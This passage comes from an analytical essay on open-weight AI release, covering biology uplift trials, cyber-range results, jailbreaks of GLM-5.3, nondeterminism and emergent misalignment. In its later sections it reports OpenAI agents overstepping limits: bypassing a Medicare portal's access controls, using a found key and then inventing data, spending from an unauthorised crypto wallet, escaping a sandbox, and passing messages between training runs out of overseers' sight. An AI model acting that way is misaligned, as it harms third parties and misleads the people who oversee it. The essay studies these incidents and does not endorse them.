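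The number of attempts is the weakest input to the estimate. One commenter pointed out that terrorists could already do enormous damage cheaply without biology but hardly ever try. The author agreed that potential bioterrorists are few but thought a handful of slightly competent attempts would justify such low probabilities. Even so, the author did not campaign against releasing these models. Open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and the author thought this would probably reduce the risk of an AI takeover enough to outweigh the deaths. People who accept the same estimate of marginal risk can therefore still disagree about release.

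### Do models help novices with biology?

Researchers can estimate how much a model improves people's success, which they call "uplift", by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing their results on safer substitutes for the real task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists earlier trials. Those from 2024 found no significant uplift. A later trial that included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 found uplift ratios of 2.53 and 1.70.

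By then models were doing very well in written tests. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But it was unclear whether such a model would let a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this question. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked by themselves on five tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%),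 compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and with so few completions they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

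Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. In a task that required selecting the right pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong answers, which novices would struggle to notice.

Models helped much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did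 when using them.

These results are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also notes that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Goertzel and Pitt's observation that terrorists rarely have the skill to use published knowledge still held to some extent in mid-2025, at least for laboratory work.

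A ratio measured in such a trial may not carry over to successful attacks, because an attacker must also obtain materials, avoid detection and release the result. Four times a very small chance is also still small. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That would still be a large increase. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's ability to use them are improving.

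### gpt-oss and the moving baseline

Before releasing weights, a developer must also consider what an attacker could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this for OpenAI before it released gpt-oss. To imitate an expert attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, they trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to answer biology questions using a web browser and to solve hacking exercises.

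The extra training raised the biology scores substantially. The altered model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, though it was about level with o3 on a set of outside tests. It generally beat the other open-weight models in the comparison, by small margins. The extra training made little difference in hacking. All the models, including o3, failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave them hints. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little and went ahead.

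The result depends heavily on including o3 in the baseline. That model was closed, and Wallace and colleagues used a version that did not refuse biology requests to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public one. If the public version's safeguards worked well, attackers could not get that much help, and a fair baseline would be lower. The comparison with open-weight models avoids this problem, but the researchers did not give those models the same extra training as gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss's lead look bigger than it was.

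Wallace and colleagues also saw a danger in considering only marginal risk, so they wanted developers to consider absolute risk too. Each developer can truthfully report that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, even as a series of releases raises the total risk to a dangerous level. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous model, the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high.

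In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that researchers should not excuse a publication on the ground that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This seems right for developers who watch one another's decisions. It is less persuasive for a single firm whose restraint would change nothing because a rival has already put an equally capable model online.

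The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how quickly the baseline for such comparisons changes. In November 2026 Reflection, the model's developer, tested whether Beam helped novices plan how to make a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did, a model only four months old. Reflection concluded that neither offered material help, but acknowledged that its small trial was not statistically significant. A trial that small could easily miss a real difference. The comparison would also make Beam look harmless if both models were equally dangerous.

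Users can also increase what a model adds by fine-tuning it after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats a comparison on release day as insufficient and recommends agreeing in advance on what should trigger a new evaluation.

### The December 2026 cyber range

The hacking results for gpt-oss were soon out of date. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 1 December AISI published results for a much harder simulation called Zero Energy, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes in detail. The simulated company had strong security controls, and the designers had not planted a route for the attacker to find.

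In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target system in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI gave the models only the objective, and the models devised experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. Few experts work for so little, which weakens the argument that criminals can always hire one.

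OpenAI counts a model as having "Critical" cyber capability if, among other possibilities, it can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal". Such a model would work out how to achieve the goal itself, whereas a compiler needs its user to supply the complete program.

These were closed models, and AISI tested them with their safeguards off. The network had automated protection but no security team watching or responding. A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, according to AISI, a real attacker would have to get past the safeguards, gain entry, and avoid the defenders or act faster than they do. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The results show that the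 models can do skilled work alone, but not how many more real attacks would succeed.

AISI's tests could also have understated what the models can do. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute said the tests show the models' minimum capabilities. Better supporting software or a human guide might improve the results.

Zero Energy is relevant to openness mainly because open-weight models have been catching up. AISI measured the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released in 2025. The institute now thinks open-weight models may match the Astra results in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

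### Scanners and penetration-testing kits

Security software, which attackers and defenders both use, is a better comparison than a text editor for a model that can break into networks. A network scanner lists the machines on a network and the services they offer. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash, which often reveals a flaw. A penetration-testing kit such as Metasploit, which is free, helps its user try known attacks on a system.

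These tools do supply skill. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that ready-made attack code lets people with very little expertise exploit some flaws. Yet the tools remain freely available, which shows that societies do not restrict every product that makes attackers more capable. There is good reason to leave these tools available, because a company can run the same scanner on its own network before a criminal does and can usually fix the flaws it finds.

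Capable models are more like security tools than like a text editor, but they do more of the work themselves. Metasploit's user must still choose a target, interpret the results and decide what to try next. A fuzzer can find an unknown flaw, but a person has to turn the crash into a working attack. The Astra models did research, built tools and made decisions in a single run. The likeness to security software therefore supports free access only if defenders gain as much from that extra ability as attackers do.

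### When does free access help defenders more?

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full weights of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own generator anyway and that defenders needed one to study.

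Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too readily from software security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also might well have found the flaw without help. These conditions don't always hold in other fields. When a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete fix was for each building to stop using master keys.

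Much AI misuse exploits human habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People have good reasons to trust familiar voices, and a software update can't stop them from doing so. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing a significant fraction of risky AI research would do security more harm than good, and that this would be true more often than in computer security. They did not consider the other benefits of openness, so they did not claim that researchers should withhold all such work.

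Their reasoning is more favourable to openness when an AI model attacks software, because people can patch software. But when someone discloses a flaw, the software's maker learns exactly what to repair, whereas when someone releases a model that finds flaws, defenders learn only that many flaws may now be easier to find. They must then run the model on their own systems, check its findings, write patches and persuade people to install them, while an attacker needs just one flaw that somebody missed.

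Defenders also have advantages, because they can inspect their own source code, watch their systems all day and test them without hiding. Kapoor and colleagues expected this better access to favour defence whether the attacker's model was open or closed. The UK government is exploring frontier models for its own cyber defence, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*. But defenders with access to a model still have to pay staff to act on what it finds. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also told them to disconnect old systems they cannot patch or monitor.

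In the invented fraud example, fraudsters took £500,000 a year without the model. If the number of attempts triples, defenders must cut the success rate to 3.3%, a third of its original level, to keep losses the same.

Some attackers benefit more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to use a publication but unable to produce its contents themselves. Published weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. They are less useful to a powerful state, which may have its own model, or to a complete beginner, who may not know what to do with one. But as models need less guidance, the zone expands to include less skilled people.

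### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, provided a test case in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained its new model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Z.ai first gave access to selected security partners, then released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. One of its founders called the model "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA.

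In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete working attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, but accepted that it could also help defenders.

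In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in a test using flaws in part of the Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On another set of tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program 4% of the time, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, never succeeded. In a separate test, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into an attack after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of about $20.

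How much these figures mean again depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 added a good deal of capability compared with earlier open-weight models but almost none compared with Claude Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, so most attackers could not use it. A supporter of openness might answer that attackers can get help from closed models too. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system that AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass in late 2025, though the time needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours. That increase would stop some attackers but only delay others.

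Anthropic sells a rival product, which is a reason for others to repeat its tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment of the model's cyber capabilities twelve days before Anthropic's report. The cost of running a large model is a barrier for an amateur who wants a private copy. Paying Z.ai to run it is much cheaper, as the 20-dollar attack shows, but the attacker then loses the privacy that makes open weights hard to police.

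Both companies gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and about five months passed between its announcement and the report on GLM-5.3. Z.ai's partners had only two weeks to deal with the many flaws that such a model can find, whereas in ordinary disclosure a software maker may get about a month to patch a single flaw. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from August, observed that the model lent credibility to both sides of the argument over openness. A longer head start would partly answer the critics' objection without keeping the weights closed permanently, but it would not protect systems that nobody patches.

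### Where defence is slow

Biological vulnerabilities are harder to patch than software vulnerabilities. Researchers must develop and test a vaccine before anyone can distribute it, and for some viruses they have never succeeded. Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example. A model that helped an attacker make a dangerous virus would also help vaccine researchers, but the attacker could finish first, as Amodei feared.

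Governments and companies can put some biological defences in place before a model's release, whereas a vaccine against a new virus has to wait until someone has identified the virus. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen what their customers request and who they are. The essay that estimated 100,000 deaths a year also suggested that much better screening could remove most of the risk from amateurs with AI help, though not from models able to assist with advanced weapons research.

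## Does an AI system behave as predictably as an editor or a compiler?

Any estimate of what a tool adds to an attack or a defence assumes that the tool does what its user asks. Editors almost always do. Critics of the comparison between editors and AI models often reply that models are unpredictable, but that word covers four different complaints:

1. The same input does not always give the same output.
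2. Nobody has written down exactly what the system should do, so nobody can fully test whether it does it.
3. A small change to the input or to the system can have large effects in unrelated places.
4. The system does things that nobody told it to do.

A product can be volatile in one of these ways and steady in the others. A program that rolls dice can give a different output each time, but its specification is simple, and a tester can check it by counting how often each number comes up. A compiler with a bug may turn the same source code into the same faulty program for years.

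### How often compilers go wrong

An ordinary text editor has little trouble with any of the four. Compilers are a fairer standard for AI because they transform the user's input much more. They are also less reliable than most people think.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers for C, the language programmers use to write most operating systems. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs that each had only one correct result under the C standard. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version disagreed with the rest, it was very probably wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance.

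Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including some used for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, mistranslated a comparison of 1 with 255, so the finished program treated 1 as the larger number. In his later dissertation, *Random testing of open source C compilers*, Yang (2014) put the total at over 450 bugs in GCC and its rival LLVM alone.

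These bugs rarely affected any given program. In a run of a million random programs, the newest GCC mistranslated about 0.005% of the tests and the newest LLVM about 0.0002%. But LLVM's error rate had earlier risen from 0.17% to 7.5% within two releases, then dropped to 0.18% in the next one. A user who upgraded at the wrong time would have had a much worse compiler without warning.

A compiler can also surprise people while working correctly. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", operations for which it places no requirement on the result, such as adding 1 to the largest number that a signed variable can hold. Compilers make programs faster by assuming that such operations never occur. Yang and colleagues describe how this affected Native Client, Google software for confining untrusted programs. A routine cleanup of the source code introduced an undefined operation,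 and the compiler then turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing. The compiler had followed the standard, and a programmer reading the source code would still have seen the check.

CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved mathematically that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning, did far better. Yang and colleagues found mistranslations in CompCert, but six were in a part the proof did not cover. Another problem arose because the formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. In response, the developers extended the proof to more of the compiler. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a mistranslation, despite about six years of processor time spent searching.

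Compilers are therefore imperfect too, but the Csmith experiment depended on two things that language models mostly lack. Each compiler's results were repeatable, so a disagreement between compilers meant a bug, and the C standard defined which outputs were correct. CompCert's developers could write a proof only because they had a precise statement of what to prove.

### Eighty versions of Richard Feynman

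A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the surrounding software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

In practice, an AI system behaves less predictably than an editor or a compiler. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on an open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City", and the responses diverged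 further after that.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. When two tokens have almost the same probability, such a difference can change which one is more likely, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

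The order of addition varies because a server handles many requests together in a batch, and its software divides the arithmetic differently depending on the batch's size. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a service may silently group one customer's prompt with those of other customers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The same thing can happen on a user's own machine with common software for running models.

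Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in a fixed order, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. But a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. Repeatability is thus largely an engineering choice, and operators usually choose speed. Some people also want outputs to vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), for example, argues that variation between runs is useful and that strict repeatability would destroy it.

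Variation between two correct answers, such as "Queens" and "New York City," matters more when somebody is testing a model. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the effect also appears in code generation and is large enough to invalidate a benchmark that doesn't account for it. Rare failures are especially hard to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 tries, a tester who runs the prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

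Making a model repeatable would help with such testing, but it would not make the model predictable in the sense people usually care about. A repeatable model gives the same answer to the same question, but a tester who has seen that answer may still be unable to predict the answer to a slightly reworded question.

### A specification for good conduct

AI developers describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec and revises it based on feedback and experience. C compiler developers also work from a written standard that changes over time, and that standard has gaps, including 191 kinds of undefined behaviour.

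The two documents differ in how far a machine can check compliance. Csmith could find a bug by comparing two numbers, but no such comparison can settle whether an answer about a medical symptom was honest, suitably cautious and helpful. The analogy with compilers is fairly good for model outputs that are easy to check, such as arithmetic or code that must pass a set of tests. For the rest, developers rely on human judgement or on other models. OpenAI, for example, has had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that users' moods had worsened, then assess whether the model had done something wrong.

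An AI grader is also unpredictable. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that bypassed a government website's access controls during a research task. The automated grader treated this inconsistently, marking some of the responses correct and others incorrect. In October 2026, another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. Csmith's method would not have worked if the program that compared the outputs had sometimes invented them.

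### Emergent misalignment

Programmers can usually tell which parts of a program a change to its source code could affect. If they change one function, the code of the others stays the same, and tests can show whether those functions still work. Native Client's lost safety check is an exception, but engineers could trace it to a particular operation and avoid that operation in future.

Fine-tuning is different because a model doesn't store each behaviour separately. Every training example adjusts weights that the model also uses for other things, so training on one task can change its behaviour on others. In 2025 researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and some of the resulting models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

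In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later found that the damage from narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. Before the fine-tuning, they recorded the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The activations for each test question partly predicted how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. The side effects are therefore not random, and a developer might one day be able to forecast them.

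The same researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions overlapped substantially. This suggests that narrow training pushes the model in a general direction, which would explain why the effect spreads. They also varied the learning schedule, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example.

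Most fine-tuning does not produce a hostile model, and companies routinely fine-tune models for ordinary work. A mistyped character can also break a conventional program, but a compiler rejects many such mistakes, and the programmer can undo the rest by restoring the old line. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a narrow job and tests it only on that job could miss the damage, since the model may still do the job well. They can go back to the original weights, but they would also lose the useful things the model learned, because there is no faulty line to remove.

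### Tools that answer and agents that act

The fourth kind of volatility requires a system that can do more than reply. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of the group that employed Yudkowsky. He complained that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, while the user decides whether to drive it.

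Karnofsky described the two designs as sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software, so they could build even a very advanced AI without the execution step. He expected such an AI to be far safer and still extraordinarily useful.

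Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that Karnofsky's complaints, including the one about tools, were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky addressed three objections. One concerned AI that improves itself. Another was that a tool might need to collect data, which is itself an action, before it could score its options. He replied that the tool could work with the data it had, use a few safe methods approved in advance, and recommend any further collection to its users, who could give it more freedom as they gained confidence in it.

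The third objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky accepted that they might, but said the remedy would then be security measures to stop them. People have built agents, often for mundane reasons. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists research reports, online purchases and software development among the jobs that agents do. A customer who wants software to buy something for them gains little from a summary of how to buy it.

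Today's language models partly support Karnofsky's view. A model outputs text, and a separate program must run any commands in that text. The same weights can power a chat window or an agent. But Karnofsky imagined a tool that would only score a list of options and display the results as instructed. He saw no reason to expect deception from such a tool, because it would have no motivations of its own. A language model does not display honest scores for a list of options. Training shapes both its calculation and its explanation, so even a system that only answers questions can mislead its user.

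Small errors also have larger effects when an AI system takes actions. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong in a way that matters, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one such error in $n$ steps is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is about 1% for a 10-step task and 63% for a 1,000-step task. A person can ignore a bad answer after reading it, but an agent may have acted on a bad step and taken many more before anybody looks.

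### OpenAI's agent incidents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May and June, in which its models did things the company had not authorised.

IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes one of the milder cases, in which a user asked for the names of lakes above a certain size. The agent worked out the correct answer with a short program. The instructions also called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that, without asking the user. In another case, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a Californian county found somebody's exposed access key and used it without permission. When that failed, it made up the figures and presented them as real data.

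The breach of an Australian government website drew more attention. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried to get routine data from a Medicare statistics portal, and got around the blocks when the portal refused some of its requests, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

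This is a real example of the problem behind the data-collection objection to tool AI. The task was to answer a question, and everything that went wrong happened while the agent was gathering facts. Karnofsky's safeguard, a short list of approved methods, would have prevented this, but it would also have ruled out much of the open-ended research that makes such agents useful.

Other cases involved money and personal data. Forlini reports that a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from the wallet to complete its task. The model's written reasoning included a concern about permission, which it dismissed on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports 53 instances in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images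 to outside websites. The most serious case, according to OpenAI, was a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by agents that had escaped a restricted environment.

The example of the blackmail letter doesn't cover these events. Its moral was that people should blame the user who did wrong, but a person who asks about lakes or medicine spending has done nothing wrong. Responsibility has to fall on the operator, the developer or nobody, and in these cases one company was both operator and developer.

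A compiler that deletes a safety check is a closer match. There too, the programmer meant no harm, and the damage came from an automatic process that followed the written rules in a way people didn't want. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that something similar happened in training at OpenAI. If a grading program fails to detect a model's cheating, it rewards the cheating, and further training makes the model more likely to cheat. But C programmers can look up the 191 kinds of operation that may cause them trouble, and no one has such a list for an agent.

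The 19 cases show that capable agents sometimes cause harm that nobody requested. They cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is, because OpenAI did not say how many tasks its agents completed without incident. The reporting is also voluntary, as Forlini noted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, so the company can leave cases out.

### Are permissions to blame?

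Defenders of the comparison can answer that a model only produces text, and that somebody connected it to a browser, left it running and let it upload files. On this view, the product's design is at fault, as it would be if an engineer connected a text editor to a bank account.

OpenAI's response to the incidents lends this argument some support. The company cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and improved its grading and monitoring. A model without internet access could not have reached the Medicare portal, whatever its weights. The argument also fits Howard's proposal to regulate deployment but not release.

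But permissions are harder to set for an agent than for an editor. OpenAI's models used an internal software repository as a message board, exchanging requests and replies between training runs that the company had meant to keep separate. They had legitimate access to the repository, but nobody had anticipated this use. In the Medicare case, the agent bypassed the portal's access controls. An operator confining an ordinary program mostly has to guard against accidents, whereas a capable agent may try one route after another until it gets through. The AISI tests, in which OpenAI's models broke into a hardened network, suggest that barriers against agents will need to be very strong.

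One way to separate the two causes is to keep the permissions fixed and change the model. If a different model had received the same refusal from the same portal and reported that the data was unavailable, there would have been no breach. Product design determines how much damage a volatile model can do, but the volatility comes from the model. The operator and the developer can therefore both reduce the risk, and the responsibility of one does not excuse the other.

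### Open and closed models

All of OpenAI's incidents involved models whose weights the company kept private, so an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions is not by itself an argument for closed models. Neither is the lack of a full specification, which affects both open and closed models.

Results are easier to repeat with open weights. Someone who downloads a model can keep the same version for years and run it with software that adds its numbers in a fixed order, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Qwen. A customer of a closed service can't control the batch size or when updates happen. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes OpenAI's warning that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI supplies an identifier to help customers track changes. A hospital or court that needed to reproduce an old result might well prefer the downloaded model.

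Volatility is the strongest argument against release when it comes to fine-tuning. A developer tests the weights it publishes but cannot test the thousands of versions that other people may make from them. Because of emergent misalignment, even a well-meaning change can invalidate those test results. The same side effects can occur when some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but the company can test the altered model and withdraw it. With open weights, that work falls to whoever made the change, who may not know it is needed. This problem is separate from deliberate misuse, although it also makes misuse harder to foresee.

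Monitoring is another difference, though its value is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI could search its records for misbehaviour, notify the victims and change the conditions for all its models at once. The developer of an open-weight model has no records of what other operators' agents do, so each operator would have to discover and report its own incidents. But OpenAI's records did not produce quick results. In mid-October it disclosed four cases from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September.

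## Can those who make or run an AI system foresee its misuse?

OpenAI's agents caused harm that no user had asked for. When a user does intend harm, people are readier to blame the toolmaker if it could have seen the misuse coming. In one sense a maker always can, because anyone who sells a million copies of a product knows that a few of the buyers are criminals. But foreseeing misuse can mean knowing any of four things:

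1. that somebody will misuse the product
2. what kind of misuse it will be
3. how severe it could be
4. which user is about to commit it

Each kind of knowledge about misuse makes a different precaution possible. A maker who knows only that misuse will occur can do little except withdraw the product. Knowing the kind of misuse lets the maker design against it, and knowing the severity helps it decide whether to sell the product at all. If the maker knows who will misuse the product, it can refuse that person and serve everyone else.

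The table compares the developer of an editing program with the publisher of an open-weight model and the host of a closed model (the company that runs it for customers).

| What they can foresee | Editor's author | Publisher of open weights | Host of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| That misuse will occur | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What kind | Barely | Partly, from tests | Partly, from tests and from watching use |
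| How severe | Yes, about as bad as with a pen | Roughly, and the estimate can go out of date | Roughly, but the host can revise it and act |
| Which user | No | No | Sometimes |

The developer of a text editor has little idea what people will write with it, but knows that the worst they could do is about the worst they could do with a pen. The developer of a capable AI model doesn't know the limit in advance, because training doesn't produce a list of what the model has learned. The developer has to test for each ability, and users may later find abilities that the tests missed.

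The harm a model could enable can also increase after release, even though its weights stay the same. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* notes that the risk would grow as people design more dangerous viruses and the designs become public. A model that could only help amateurs follow known methods would then help them follow more dangerous ones.

Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a host can watch how people use its model after launch and respond, but a publisher of weights can't see what people do with the copies they download. Some companies run open-weight models for paying customers, however, and can monitor use much as a closed model's developer can.

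### Howard's general-purpose computer

Several supporters of openness argue that developers cannot prevent misuse in the model itself, even when they foresee it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) called AI models general-purpose computing devices. He wrote that guaranteeing nobody could use one for harm would be like trying to make a computer that nobody could use to email a blackmail threat.

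Howard was writing against proposals to license the developers of the most powerful models. He argued that if regulators insisted on a guarantee against misuse, developers could give it only by stopping people from using models directly and offering them a narrow service instead, such as ChatGPT. The few people with full access would then have an enormous advantage, and others would try to steal the weights or spend the $100 million or so that he thought it cost to train a model. He feared that the resulting concentration of power could do more damage than the misuse. He therefore wanted governments to punish harmful uses and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, but not to regulate training.

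Howard is right that nobody can guarantee that a system won't be misused, but few safety rules demand a guarantee. A pharmacist cannot guarantee that no customer will misuse a painkiller, but can limit how many packets each one buys. Howard's own reasoning also implies that restrictions work to some extent. If a service is far weaker than the full model behind it, keeping the weights private limits criminals as well as everyone else. His case therefore better supports the claim that restrictions take too much from legitimate users than the claim that developers cannot limit misuse.

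The white paper Howard was answering had argued that regulators should require tests before deployment, because AI capabilities are hard to predict. Howard called this a non sequitur, since a model harms nobody until someone uses it. His reply is fair when applied to training, because a developer can train a model, test it and then decide what to do. But release is irreversible, so any test meant to inform the decision to release a model has to come first, even if all the harm comes later.

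Howard also suggested that AI could help foresee misuse. He reasoned that defenders can use a model to find any weak point in sensitive infrastructure that the model could exploit, since it can't exploit one it can't find. He admitted that fixing the weakness might be a big job. In his example, if a desktop DNA printer turned out to be able to produce a dangerous pathogen, someone would have to secure every such printer.

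### Motors and phishing emails

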